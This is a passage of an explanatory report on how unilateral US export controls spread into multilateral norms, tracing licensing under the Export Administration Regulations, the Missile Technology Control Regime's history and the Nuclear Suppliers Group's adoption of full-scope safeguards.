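# Unilateral export rules as a route to multilateral AI norms

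## What export controls are and how a national rule spreads

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Most states control weapons this way. Many also control dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as precision machine tools and fast computer chips. Each state writes and enforces its own controls, so a buyer blocked by one government may find an equivalent product in another country. Specialists call this foreign availability, and it gives any state that restricts its exports alone a reason to want other states to adopt similar controls.

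Sometimes a leading supplier restricts its own exports first, hoping that other states will follow and that its unilateral rule will grow into a multilateral norm, a shared expectation about conduct that states accept as justified whether or not it is legally binding. The United States has done this with missile technology and encryption, and recently with the chips that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems and some of the most capable AI models. According to *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows unilateral controls for specific American interests but treats coordinated controls as generally more effective in the long run.

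### One licence application

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, regulates American dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations. Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses. For example, oil prospectors and designers of missile guidance systems both use gravimeters, which measure tiny differences in gravity.

Under BIS's *Part 732*, the official guide to the regulations, the company first establishes what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. It then looks the instrument up on the Commerce Control List and finds it at entry 6A007. The company can ask BIS to classify the item, but if it classifies the item itself and makes a mistake, it is still responsible for not having the required licence. An item with no entry belongs to a residual category, EAR99, and can usually be exported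 without a licence.

The entry lists the reasons for control, which for 6A007 are national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. Each reason corresponds to a column in a chart of countries. If there is an X where the column meets the row for the buyer's country, the company needs a licence unless a published exception applies.

An export may also need a licence because of its buyer or use, whether or not the item is on the control list. BIS forbids unlicensed exports of any item under its jurisdiction to certain nuclear, missile and chemical or biological weapons projects. Rules that cover unlisted items in this way are called catch-all controls. BIS can also tell a single company by letter that a particular sale needs a licence, without publishing a rule. Exporters call this an is-informed letter.

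If the company does need a licence, it applies to BIS. According to the National Law Review, the application usually includes technical specifications, quantities and values, the names and owners of everyone involved, and a statement of the end use, often with a certificate signed by the buyer. BIS's *Part 750* gives the agency nine days to approve the application, return it, announce that it intends to refuse, or send it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend an answer, and BIS treats silence as no objection. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President.

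All this is supposed to take at most 90 days, but BIS does not count the time it spends checking the buyer abroad or waiting for assurances from the buyer's government, so a hard case can take much longer. A company that receives notice of refusal has 20 days to respond and can later appeal. An approved licence covers only the item, parties and use in the application, and a false statement in the paperwork voids it.

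Applying export controls takes a lot of judgement, so two states with identical control lists can reach opposite decisions about selling the same gravimeter to the same buyer.

### How far the rule reaches

American export controls also apply to items that have already left the country. BIS's *Part 734* defines a re-export as the shipment of an item under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another, and a re-export needs a licence on much the same terms as the original export. Sharing information inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a deemed export. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague, BIS treats this as an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. BIS has no jurisdiction over published information, meaning information anyone can freely obtain, with a few exceptions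 such as some encryption software.

Foreign products can also fall under American law if they contain enough controlled American content. This is measured by the de minimis share, the value of that content divided by the value of the whole product. The threshold is 25% for most destinations and 10% for embargoed countries such as Iran. So a German firm whose $100,000 machine contains $20,000 of controlled American parts can generally sell it to Brazil without US permission, but not to Iran. For a few products the threshold is zero, so any controlled American content puts them under American law.

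A foreign direct product rule goes further. It can cover a product with no American parts if the maker used specified US technology or software, or made the product in a plant whose essential equipment derives from such technology. In August 2026 the regulations contained eleven of these rules, each limited to certain products. Most also applied only to certain destinations, uses or buyers, but the rules for advanced computing chips and for AI model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) covered items bound for anywhere in the world. Washington can therefore restrict sales by factories that have never shipped anything to or from the United States, if they depend on American tools.

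### The regimes

Supplier states also coordinate. Their oldest postwar forum was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, explains in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022) that CoCom kept separate lists for nuclear, military and dual-use items, and that members could export the most sensitive items only with everyone's consent. The members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet bloc, its main target, had collapsed. Four groups remain, and officials call them the multilateral export control regimes.

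| Regime | Founded | Covers | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology | India's nuclear test of 1974 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and, later, biological weapons | Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, and related dual-use items | Worry among the G7 countries about the spread of nuclear-capable missiles |
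| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use items | The end of CoCom |

SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, described the regimes in a June 2026 backgrounder as informal groups that decide by consensus. They agree on guidelines and control lists, which each member applies through its own law and licensing officers. No treaty obliges a member to do so, and a member that ignores the guidelines faces no formal penalty. The European Union nevertheless bases its common export control law on the lists, and many states outside the regimes use them too. The one binding element comes from outside the regimes, in UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to regulate trade that could help spread weapons of mass destruction.

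Under CoCom's consensus rule, one member could block a sensitive sale. In today's regimes, consensus instead lets one member block a new control, as Russia has done in the Wassenaar Arrangement. States that still want the control can agree on it in a small group outside the regimes, which makes it a plurilateral control.

### Compliance, adoption and agreement

When a US rule takes effect and other countries seem to go along with it, any of three things may have happened.

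Foreign firms may be complying with American law, since BIS can cut them off from American parts and software if they don't. Their own governments don't have to do anything, and may even protest. Compliance can be very effective while it lasts, but it ends if Washington drops the rule and weakens as firms find ways to build the product without American inputs.

Adoption means that another state has written an equivalent control into its own law. That control covers goods with no American content, the state's own officials decide on the licences, and it stays in force if US policy changes. For certain machines that print circuits on chips, for example, BIS sets the de minimis threshold at zero when the machines are going to advanced chip production, unless the exporting country has put them on its own control list. A footnote in the US regulations records that Japan did so on July 23, 2023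 and the Netherlands on September 9, 2024. Once each country had its own control, Washington could rely to some degree on that country's government instead of on the firms.

A country can adopt a rule without acting on it. In one study of international treaties on welfare rights, many countries ratified, but only the developed ones went on to spend more on welfare. For an export control, the equivalent check is whether the state ever refuses a licence or prosecutes a smuggler.

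Agreement on the reason for a rule is harder to see. The best evidence is a state that refuses a profitable customer or a friendly government, explains the refusal in its own terms, and keeps the control after the leader has relaxed its version. The burden of proof is another clue. The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi suggests in *Transnational diffusion* (2012) that it shifts, as a norm takes hold, from those who want the restriction to those who want to sell.

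A state can adopt a control without accepting the reason for it, but some reasons persuade more governments than others. The regimes' controls apply to all destinations and rest on a concern, shared by most governments, about the spread of dangerous weapons. SIPRI warns that controls aimed at a single rival, or used as leverage in trade negotiations, invite retaliation and erode trust in export controls generally. Ford, who favours tougher controls on China, argues that even Cold War enemies could agree that they did not want more nuclear powers, but that no such common interest supports limits on the conventional technology that rivals use against each other.

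### Why states follow

Political scientists call the spread of policies from one country to another diffusion. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say that diffusion occurs when one government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". Governments can also adopt similar policies independently. India's nuclear test alarmed several suppliers at once, and some might have tightened their rules without another country's example. Similar laws passed within a few years of each other are therefore weak evidence of diffusion. The article distinguishes four mechanisms of diffusion, each of which should leave different evidence in the historical record.

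Coercion means that a powerful state changes a weaker state's incentives until the weaker state adopts a policy it would otherwise have refused. To show coercion, Simmons and colleagues want researchers to name the coercer, prove that it wanted the policy, and identify the channel through which it applied pressure. The states most dependent on the coercer should also be the most likely to move. A US law of 1951, which threatened to cut off aid to allies that sold strategic goods to communist countries, is a very clear example of such a channel. Often there is no explicit threat, and a large state's own actions leave others little choice but to follow. Governments sometimes welcome outside pressure as cover for an unpopular step they already wanted to take, so a minister's complaint about American bullying is weak evidence of coercion by itself.

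Competition spreads policies when governments copy or anticipate each other's policies to win or keep business, and tax cuts are the standard example. It should mostly discourage export controls, because countries that don't restrict sales can take the orders. A sign of this is a government that delays or weakens a control and points to rival sellers. But competition can also raise standards. After California tightened its car emission rules in the 1970s, carmakers redesigned their cars to keep that market, and having paid for the change, they had an interest in seeing the same rules adopted elsewhere. Similarly, a foreign firm already bound by an American export rule might lobby its own government to bind its competitors as well.

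Learning occurs when a government changes its beliefs after seeing what a policy did elsewhere. If learning is at work, adoption should follow visible results, and officials should cite those results. Governments may still learn the wrong lesson. Gilardi describes how Chile's bold pension privatisation of 1981 impressed its neighbours more than the evidence warranted. Export controls are hard to learn from because when one succeeds, a weapon is not built, and that is hard to see. Failures are easier to see, and the Australia Group grew out of the discovery that Iraq had bought some of the ingredients for its chemical weapons through ordinary trade.

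Emulation means adopting a policy because it looks like what a responsible state does, whatever its effects. Signs of it include adoption by states with little to control and careless copying. Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so literally that its law referred to the Mexican constitution and put Venezuela itself on the list. Researchers often measure emulation by counting earlier adopters, but Gilardi notes that others have used similar counts to measure learning or competition, so a count alone cannot show which of these led a state to adopt.

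Bargaining should be treated as a separate mechanism, although the literature on policy diffusion usually counts rewards as a form of coercion. A threat makes a state worse off if it refuses, whereas a bargain makes it better off if it accepts, through money, access to technology or membership in a club. The evidence of a bargain is a dated package in which each side gives something, and the policy should weaken if the rewards stop. The European Union's offer of membership in return for reforms worked well until its 2004 enlargement, then less well, because reforms were politically harder at home for the remaining candidates, including Serbia and Turkey.

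In practice, a threat and an offer can be hard to tell apart. When the United States extends its jurisdiction over a foreign industry and then offers to withdraw it from any country that passes a matching law, the offer is a reward only because the United States claimed jurisdiction first.

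## Missile technology: from a US policy to a 35-state regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) grew out of a rule for American exporters. In 1972 the United States banned exports of its satellite launcher technology, subject to case-by-case review, and offered to launch other countries' satellites at cost instead. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) attributes the ban to the spread of missiles and growing foreign competition in the launch business. Security and commercial concerns remained hard to separate in later decades because satellite launchers and ballistic missiles use almost the same technology.

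### The directive of 1982

Between 1978 and 1981, South Korea tested a ballistic missile, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy, India tested its own satellite launcher, and a West German company test-fired a rocket in Libya. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen 1997) points out that several of the countries that worried Washington also had nuclear programmes with suspected military aims. All of them depended on parts and know-how from a few industrial states. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned in its 1980 report that a buyer could acquire American missile technology component by component, through ordinary commercial licences.

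Ronald Reagan responded on November 30, 1982, by signing the White House directive *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy*. It ordered agencies to refuse exports that would help a foreign country build missiles able to carry nuclear warheads, with exemptions for some friends and allies, such as Britain. From the beginning, the policy also told agencies to seek the cooperation of other supplier nations. Officials reviewing a licence had to consider whether the buyer could get the item from another country, so that Washington could open talks with that supplier.

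### Seven suppliers bargain

American officials talked first to Britain, and soon afterwards to France, West Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan. They left out the Soviet Union, which dominated the trade in complete missiles. The official reason was that a deal among close allies would be simpler and Moscow could join later. Bowen thinks it more likely that Washington expected Moscow, which earned money and influence from missile sales, to be uninterested or even hostile.

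Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, wanted a strict treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The allies refused, and *MTCR* (2018), a blog post by a former State Department officer who worked on the early talks, describes their objections. Many developing countries already resented the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and denied them to everyone else, and a missile treaty would have added to the grievance. The allies were also resisting American pressure in CoCom and did not want a second forum for it. The Europeans built their space rockets jointly, shipping parts between countries for assembly, and worried that controls on rocket parts would force the European Space Agency to file a great many licence applications.

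The officer places the final agreement after Reagan left office, almost two years too late, so the post is better evidence for the arguments than for the dates. Richard Speier, who joined the Defense Department in 1982 and helped negotiate the regime, gives a first-hand account from the Pentagon side in *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995). Vann Van Diepen, who later led American work on the regime, warns in a foreword that Speier's account reflects a dislike of the State Department. The officer and Speier were on opposite sides of the same dispute, which suggests that US agencies spent a good part of the 1980s negotiating with each other.

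According to Bowen, the United States needed about 18 months to persuade all six partners that controls on missiles would fail without controls on space launchers. Controlling launchers meant licensing dual-use goods as well as weapons, and it put joint space projects with non-members at risk. The seven governments reached a consensus in March 1985. France then delayed the announcement by demanding American concessions on the Treaty of Rarotonga, an unrelated agreement that created a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific, where France tested its nuclear weapons. On April 16, 1987, the seven governments exchanged diplomatic notes and published their guidelines.

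The United States secured restrictions, including those on launchers, that Ozga describes as "virtually identical" to its existing ones. The allies avoided a treaty and an inspectorate, kept control of their own licensing, and obtained a statement that the guidelines would not impede national space programmes that could not contribute to nuclear delivery. Competition normally discourages export controls, but it gave the seven a reason to want a shared list, which was meant to stop any member from gaining a commercial advantage over the others.

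### The threshold and the trade-off rule

Members divide the controlled items into two categories. Category I contains complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, together with their major parts, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. It covers satellite launchers and research rockets as well as missiles. Under the MTCR's guidelines, governments apply a "strong presumption to deny" such exports whatever their purpose. They may approve one on rare occasions, with binding assurances from the buyer's government, but may never export factories for making Category I items. Category II contains less sensitive items, many of them dual-use, such as propellants, structural materials and navigation equipment. Governments review these case by case and have much more freedom to approve them.

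*The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) quotes Speier's explanation of the 500 kg and 300 km thresholds. A crude nuclear warhead weighs about 500 kg, and 300 km is the strategic distance in the smallest regions where a nuclear war seemed likely. The Canadian government also called 300 km a convenient and achievable figure to build controls around, so the range threshold was partly a diplomatic choice.

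The rule applies to the rocket's actual capability, whatever the seller advertises. A rocket flies further with a lighter warhead, so a seller could otherwise escape the rule by advertising a heavy warhead and a short range. A hypothetical single-stage rocket shows how much difference this makes. It weighs 800 kg empty, carries 3,000 kg of propellant, and expels its exhaust at 2,300 metres per second. The seller advertises an 800 kg warhead and a range of 280 km, which is under the limit.

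The rocket equation multiplies the exhaust speed by the natural logarithm of the launch mass divided by the mass left when the fuel runs out:

2,300 × ln(4,600 ÷ 1,600) ≈ 2,430 metres per second

Gravity and air resistance might take away 770 of this, which leaves 1,660. On a flat Earth, a missile that coasts from a 45-degree angle travels roughly its speed squared divided by the acceleration of gravity, so 1,660² ÷ 9.81 gives about 280 km, as advertised. With a 500 kg warhead the figures become:

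2,300 × ln(4,300 ÷ 1,300) ≈ 2,750 metres per second

Subtracting the same 770 m/s leaves 1,980 m/s, and the range rises to about 400 km. The rocket therefore belongs in Category I. Its range exceeds 300 km with any warhead lighter than about 740 kg.

The United States and China disagreed over whether the regime's limits covered the M-11, a Chinese missile with a stated range of 280 km. American officials calculated that with a smaller warhead it could fly more than 300 km while still carrying more than 500 kg. In 1994 China accepted the American reading, under which the limits cover any missile with enough energy to carry 500 kg for 300 km, "regardless of its demonstrated or advertised combination of range and payload".

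Chemical and biological warheads can be much lighter than nuclear ones, and inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had designed several for its missiles. In January 1993 the members extended the presumption of denial to any missile, regardless of range or payload, that the exporting government judges the buyer intends to use to deliver weapons of mass destruction. They also added complete rockets with a range of at least 300 km to Category II, regardless of payload. The test of intended use leaves more to each government's judgement than the range and payload limits do.

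### The founders fail the first test

Within months of the announcement, it emerged that companies in several member states were helping Argentina build Condor II, a rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 km. Argentina described it as a satellite launcher. According to American intelligence, the project ultimately aimed to supply Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each.

The United States blocked sales of American technology to one of the suppliers, the Italian company SNIA-BPD, and resumed them in April 1988 after Italy had addressed American concerns. In July 1989 Italian prosecutors charged nine former SNIA-BPD employees with illegal exports. Italy had agreed to the rule in 1987, but the dates suggest that it enforced the rule because of pressure on a company that depended on American technology.

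The United States did not always enforce its own rule either. In January 1989 a Pentagon official complained of having tried for two years to get the Commerce Department to control rocket-propellant mixers. The following year the State Department secured the return to Brazil of seven rocket casings that had gone to the United States for heat treatment, although the Pentagon objected that this broke American policy.

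France read the guidelines more loosely than the United States did. In 1989 it planned to transfer rocket engine technology to Brazil, and argued that the guidelines allowed this if Brazil promised to use it peacefully. After an American protest France seemed to withdraw, but it reconsidered when China, which was outside the regime and could make the sale instead, approached Brazil. The Bush administration eventually persuaded France to drop engine transfers to both Brazil and India.

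### Enlargement and the sanctions law of 1990

The regime began to enlarge in order to close a loophole. The European Community planned to remove its internal trade barriers by the end of 1992, after which a controlled part could have moved freely from a member of the regime to a non-member and on to a missile programme. The founders divided up the recruiting. France took the lead with the rest of the Community, Britain approached Norway and Sweden, West Germany approached Austria and Finland, and Italy approached Switzerland, according to a British diplomatic file summarised in Nonproarchive's *Pages 97-99 from FCO 46-8067* (2023). By January 1993 the regime had 22 members.

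These states needed little persuading to join. Ireland and New Zealand, which had little missile technology to control, said they wanted to avoid becoming transit points for smugglers. Ozga lists other motives, including the hope of easier access to dual-use technology and the wish to belong to a select group of developed states. In the diffusion literature's terms, these motives combine bargaining and emulation.

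The United States put more pressure on countries less closely allied with it. In November 1990, against the Bush administration's wishes, Congress passed a law requiring sanctions on American or foreign companies that took part in exports the regime prohibits. Depending on the violation, a company could lose American export licences, access to the American market or US government contracts. During an earlier attempt to pass such a law, Senator Richard Lugar warned that allies would stop sharing information about their own companies if doing so could lead to American sanctions. In January 1990, the British minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that it was not the policy of Britain, a founding member, to seek sanctions on foreign countries or companies over the regime (Hansard 1990).

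The law penalised violations and also made membership more valuable. The president could not impose sanctions on an export that another member's government had authorised, unless the exporter had obtained the permission by fraud. A non-member could get similar protection by becoming an adherent, which means promising the United States to follow the guidelines without joining. Ozga notes that China, Israel and South Africa showed interest in the regime only after members had begun to scrutinise their exports or had sanctioned them.

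Even within the regime it had created, the United States again acted alone in December 1990, when it introduced a catch-all export control for missile and chemical or biological weapons projects. The Commerce Department had opposed the control because foreign competitors would not face the same restriction. After the Gulf War, Washington urged the other members to adopt similar controls, and in 1992 it called on all of them to do so.

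### Pressure and reward, country by country

For most of the countries that the regime once targeted, it is possible to list the penalties and the offers separately.

| Country | Pressure | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Members' technology embargo, US diplomacy | Membership, but no launcher programme | Ended Condor II in 1990, joined in 1993 |
| Israel | US threats to sanction firms that dealt with South Africa and to cut defence business | Protection from US sanctions as an adherent | Pledged to follow the guidelines in 1991 |
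| South Africa | Two-year US sanctions on its arms company Armscor | Membership and better access to sensitive technology | Ended its launcher programme by 1993, joined in 1995 |
| Brazil | Members' technology embargo | Permission to keep its launcher and import parts for it | Gave up military missiles, joined in 1995 |
| Russia | US sanctions in 1992 | Entry to the commercial launch market and the space station | Joined in 1995, kept its missiles |
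| China | US sanctions over missile technology for Pakistan | Removal of those sanctions | Made pledges from 1992, never admitted |
| India | US sanctions in 1992 | US, French and Russian support for membership | Joined in 2016, kept its missiles |

Russia best shows the difference between the two. The Soviet Union agreed to follow the guidelines in June 1990, although according to a British embassy letter summarised in Nonproarchive's *Pages 94-96 from FCO 46-8067* (2023), the Soviets preferred to speak loosely of "export guidelines" rather than name the regime. Months later Moscow agreed to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them. In 1992 the United States sanctioned the Russian and Indian space organisations involved and threatened Russia's access to the satellite launch market and the international space station, but nothing changed while George H. W. Bush was in office.

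In 1993 Russia agreed to deliver the engines without the production technology and to follow the guidelines. At the same time, it signed an agreement with the United States that gave it access to the commercial launch market. Since the sanctions were already in place, market access seems to have persuaded Russia to agree. But Speier told Congress in 1997 that Russia had kept transferring the technology after promising to stop, and had reportedly completed 60 to 80% of the transfers.

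Brazil benefited from a change in the American offer. Until 1993 the United States by default refused launcher technology even to fellow members. That September the Clinton administration decided that a country could join and keep a civilian launcher if it gave up offensive missiles, and could then apply for imports from other members. The deal resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange of civilian nuclear technology for a promise not to build weapons. Critics complained that the regime was turning into a "missile supermarket". Argentina had given up its rocket too early to benefit. South Africa had closed its launcher programme partly because it could not compete in the commercial market. American officials had also made this argument, so learning may have played some part.

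Ukraine wanted to join on the same terms as Russia, which had kept its long-range missiles, and for years refused to give up its short-range Scuds. Ukraine joined in 1998. By 2016 the United States was willing to admit India, a nuclear-armed country that had long called the regime discriminatory, without asking it to give up any missiles. Spector compares this to the treatment of the established nuclear powers. Countries had at first earned membership by renouncing missiles, but India's membership recognised a status it had gained by building them.

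China's case shows the limits of lifting sanctions as a reward. China gave a written pledge in 1992 and a more specific one in 1994, and both times the United States lifted sanctions imposed over the M-11 missile. In November 2000 it promised not to help other countries build nuclear-capable ballistic missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, it published its missile export control list in August 2002 and applied for membership in 2004. The list closely matched the regime's own, so China had formally adopted the controls. But Chinese companies kept supplying missile programmes, and the members did not admit China because they doubted its enforcement. American officials have generally blamed the continued supply on weak enforcement in a very large export economy rather than on deliberate policy.

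China also never accepted the reason for the rule. Its officials pointed out that fighter aircraft can deliver nuclear weapons too, and that the regime restricted what China sold but not what the United States sold. An American official had more or less conceded the point in 1987, saying there was no feasible way to impose comparable controls on the aircraft market, worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

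### Did it slow the missiles?

Spector credits diplomacy based on the regime's standards with many results. Besides the cases above, Taiwan abandoned a launcher programme, several eastern European states destroyed their larger missiles, and Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its own. But he says outside events helped in virtually every case, including changes of government, the end of the Soviet Union and a general wish to join the Western economy. Several of these countries were also giving up nuclear weapons programmes at the time, which made long-range missiles less useful to them.

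Knox (2017), a University of Pennsylvania paper, compiled data on the ballistic missiles every country held in May 2017, traced their spread over time and by region, and concluded that the regime had slowed it. But the regime's early years coincided with the end of the Cold War and of much Soviet arms supply, which may also have slowed the spread. An article published by the Arms Control Association calls the regime's achievements "minimal at best and dubious at worst", and argues that enlargement lowered the entry standards and made consensus harder.

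Testimony from would-be buyers of the technology is more direct evidence. Officials in the missile programmes of China, India, Ukraine and Russia, whose accounts informed a paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, said that multilateral controls had delayed or blocked access to many technologies or made them more expensive. Brazil's air force announced in March 1988 that it could not build its satellite launcher before 1992 because of the restrictions. These sources had some reason to blame foreigners for their own delays, but their explanation fits how the controls work.

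The main objection is that North Korea, Iran and Pakistan all built missiles that can carry a nuclear warhead more than 1,000 km. Pakistan got help from China. North Korea exported Scuds and the means to make them to Iran and Syria, and the United States had almost no leverage over it because it was already isolated and needed the money. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* adds that restraint by Western sellers can raise the profits of suppliers who stay outside the regime.

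Defenders of the regime usually reply that it made missile programmes more expensive and slowed them down. Controls do seem to have delayed the programmes of Iran, Iraq and North Korea, perhaps by years, but they could not stop a government that was willing to pay and had a partner outside the regime. In 1997 Bowen accepted the analyst Aaron Karp's view that controls had largely confined the three countries to technology derived from old Soviet missiles, and that this would continue for the foreseeable future. That forecast was wrong. By 2018, according to Spector, North Korea had demonstrated a missile able to fly about 8,000 km.

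Enforcement inside the regime was uneven too. In the regime's first 29 months, the United States refused 29 licences, while all the other members together reported 13 refusals. American auditors found in 2002 that 65% of members were late in reporting refusals to the others, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* reports that the problem continued. Late reports give a refused buyer time to try another member.

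### The regime in 2026

The MTCR still has 35 members, and India was the last to join. Russia remains a member, so any change to the list or the guidelines needs its consent. Since 2020 the United States has applied the presumption of denial more loosely to some drones, a change that Ford (2020) defended in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*.

The control list is also used outside the regime's membership. The UN Security Council has used it to define which missile goods states may not send to North Korea and Iran, prohibiting transfers that regime members could otherwise approve at their discretion. Cyprus and Iraq adopted the list to meet their duties under Resolution 1540. Estonia, Latvia and Kazakhstan formally promised to follow the regime's guidelines without being members.

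The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, which dates from 2002, is a broader agreement that covers the missiles themselves. It is open to all states, and well over a hundred have subscribed. Subscribers promise to show restraint in developing and testing ballistic missiles and to announce launches in advance. The code is not legally binding and does not ban any missile. Because any state can join, it avoids the old complaint about a suppliers' club, but its commitments are much weaker.

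China has not subscribed to the Code. In July 2026 it test-fired a submarine-launched missile. In August the United States and other countries complained at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that recent missile tests in the Pacific had not followed standard practice on advance notice, and called on the countries concerned to implement the Code. China's foreign ministry accused them of political motives, hypocrisy and double standards, according to China Military's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026).

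## Nuclear exports: a supply condition that others adopted after 14 years

In 1978 Congress put a condition on nuclear exports into American law, and it took 14 years for the other main suppliers to agree to it. The condition concerned safeguards, the inspections and accounting checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. By comparison, the United States got six allies to accept its missile export rules in less than five years.

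### One reactor or the whole country

If a supplier asks for safeguards only on what it sells, inspectors track the fuel that goes into a reactor sold this way and the plutonium that comes out, but the buyer can run a second, home-built plant that is not inspected. Under a policy of full-scope safeguards, the supplier sells only if the buyer accepts inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those it developed itself.

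Most countries accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty requires them of every member except the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises. However, it lets suppliers sell to a country outside the treaty as long as safeguards cover the exported items and the nuclear material made with them. A buyer could therefore import reactors and accept fewer inspections by staying out of the treaty. Requiring full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply removes that advantage. In the 1970s the condition mattered mainly for India, Pakistan, Israel, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Spain.

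### The suppliers' first rules

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives, reports that Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, and his planning staff decided two months later to call the main suppliers together. They invited Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union. The meetings, held in London from 1975, became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

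The seven quickly agreed on a "trigger list" of items that none of them would export without safeguards on those items. Agreeing to require full-scope safeguards was harder. In September 1975 British officials counted four of the seven in favour and two more who would go along if France did. But France had refused before the meetings began. It had not joined the NPT, which it considered discriminatory, and its officials did not want a nuclear version of CoCom.

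British officials tried to get round the refusal with a "contamination" rule, under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. The Americans doubted that France would like this any better. They hoped the prospect of it would push France towards a compromise that required full-scope safeguards only for the most sensitive exports, but this failed too.

Money was also at stake. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil power reactors and the technology to enrich uranium and separate plutonium, two processes that can each yield material for a bomb, in a deal worth around 12 billion marks. France was planning to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. *German Nuclear Export Policy and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Krause 2005) recalls that the German government defended the Brazilian deal on the grounds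 that IAEA safeguards would cover everything it delivered. American officials feared that Brazil would copy the technology in a secret plant. Brazil did run a secret programme, which a civilian government ended in 1990.

The group's guidelines, which the IAEA published in February 1978 for 15 governments, did not include the condition. They required safeguards on exported items, physical protection against theft, a promise from the buyer not to make nuclear explosives, and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. France accepted them partly because common rules would stop suppliers from winning orders by setting weaker conditions. The same commercial motive later helped the missile talks.

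### The law of 1978

The United States enacted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act on March 10, 1978, a month after the guidelines appeared. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional export criterion and procedures*, no American company may export nuclear material, reactors or sensitive nuclear technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless IAEA safeguards cover all that state's peaceful nuclear activities. Buyers had 18 to 24 months to comply. The president could waive the condition if refusing a sale would seriously harm non-proliferation aims or endanger common defence, but Congress then had 60 days to block the export. The Act also ordered the president to take "immediate and vigorous steps" to get other countries to agree to common export policies (U.S. Code, *Export policies relating to peaceful nuclear activities and international nuclear trade*).

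Washington was not the first to adopt the condition. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Strulak, 1993), by the Polish diplomat who chaired the group's 1992 meeting, lists the national decisions up to 1990. Two Nonproarchive summaries of British files, *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023) and *Page 4 from FCO 177-96* (2023), give those from 1991.

| Year | Suppliers adopting full-scope safeguards as a condition |
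|---|---|
| 1976 | Canada |
| 1977 | Australia, Sweden |
| 1978 | United States, Poland, Czechoslovakia |
| 1989 | Japan |
| 1990 | Germany |
| 1991 | Britain, France, Belgium, Netherlands, Switzerland |
| 1992 | All 27 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group |

Canada had its own reason to adopt the condition, since India had used a Canadian reactor. Poland and Czechoslovakia belonged to the Soviet bloc, where American pressure had little effect.

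The 1978 Act also required trading partners to give the United States a veto over the reprocessing of American-supplied fuel, which caused more trouble with allies. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, had one month to agree to renegotiate its agreements. It refused, and American nuclear exports to the Community stopped. In July 1978 Euratom agreed to "discuss" the matter and exports resumed, but by February 1981 it had still not entered what it would call negotiations, according to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), a report by the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. The report found much stronger foreign hostility than American policymakers had expected.

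Japan considered parts of the Act onerous and unilateral. West Germans objected that the United States seemed to put non-proliferation ahead of nuclear power. Even Australia, whose own export rules were stricter, wanted the United States to rely less on its own influence and more on the IAEA. India argued that withholding fuel from its Tarapur power station would break a 1963 agreement, and the United States kept approving some shipments. Argentina, which rejected supplier conditions altogether, bought a reactor from West Germany and a heavy water plant from Switzerland. The GAO could not measure how many sales American companies had lost because of the Act, but judged that it put them at some disadvantage.

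### Thirteen years without a meeting

The suppliers did not meet as a group between September 1977 and March 1991. Strulak, who took part in the London talks, attributes this mainly to some members' commercial interests, and notes that attempts in the mid-1980s to reopen the question of full-scope safeguards failed.

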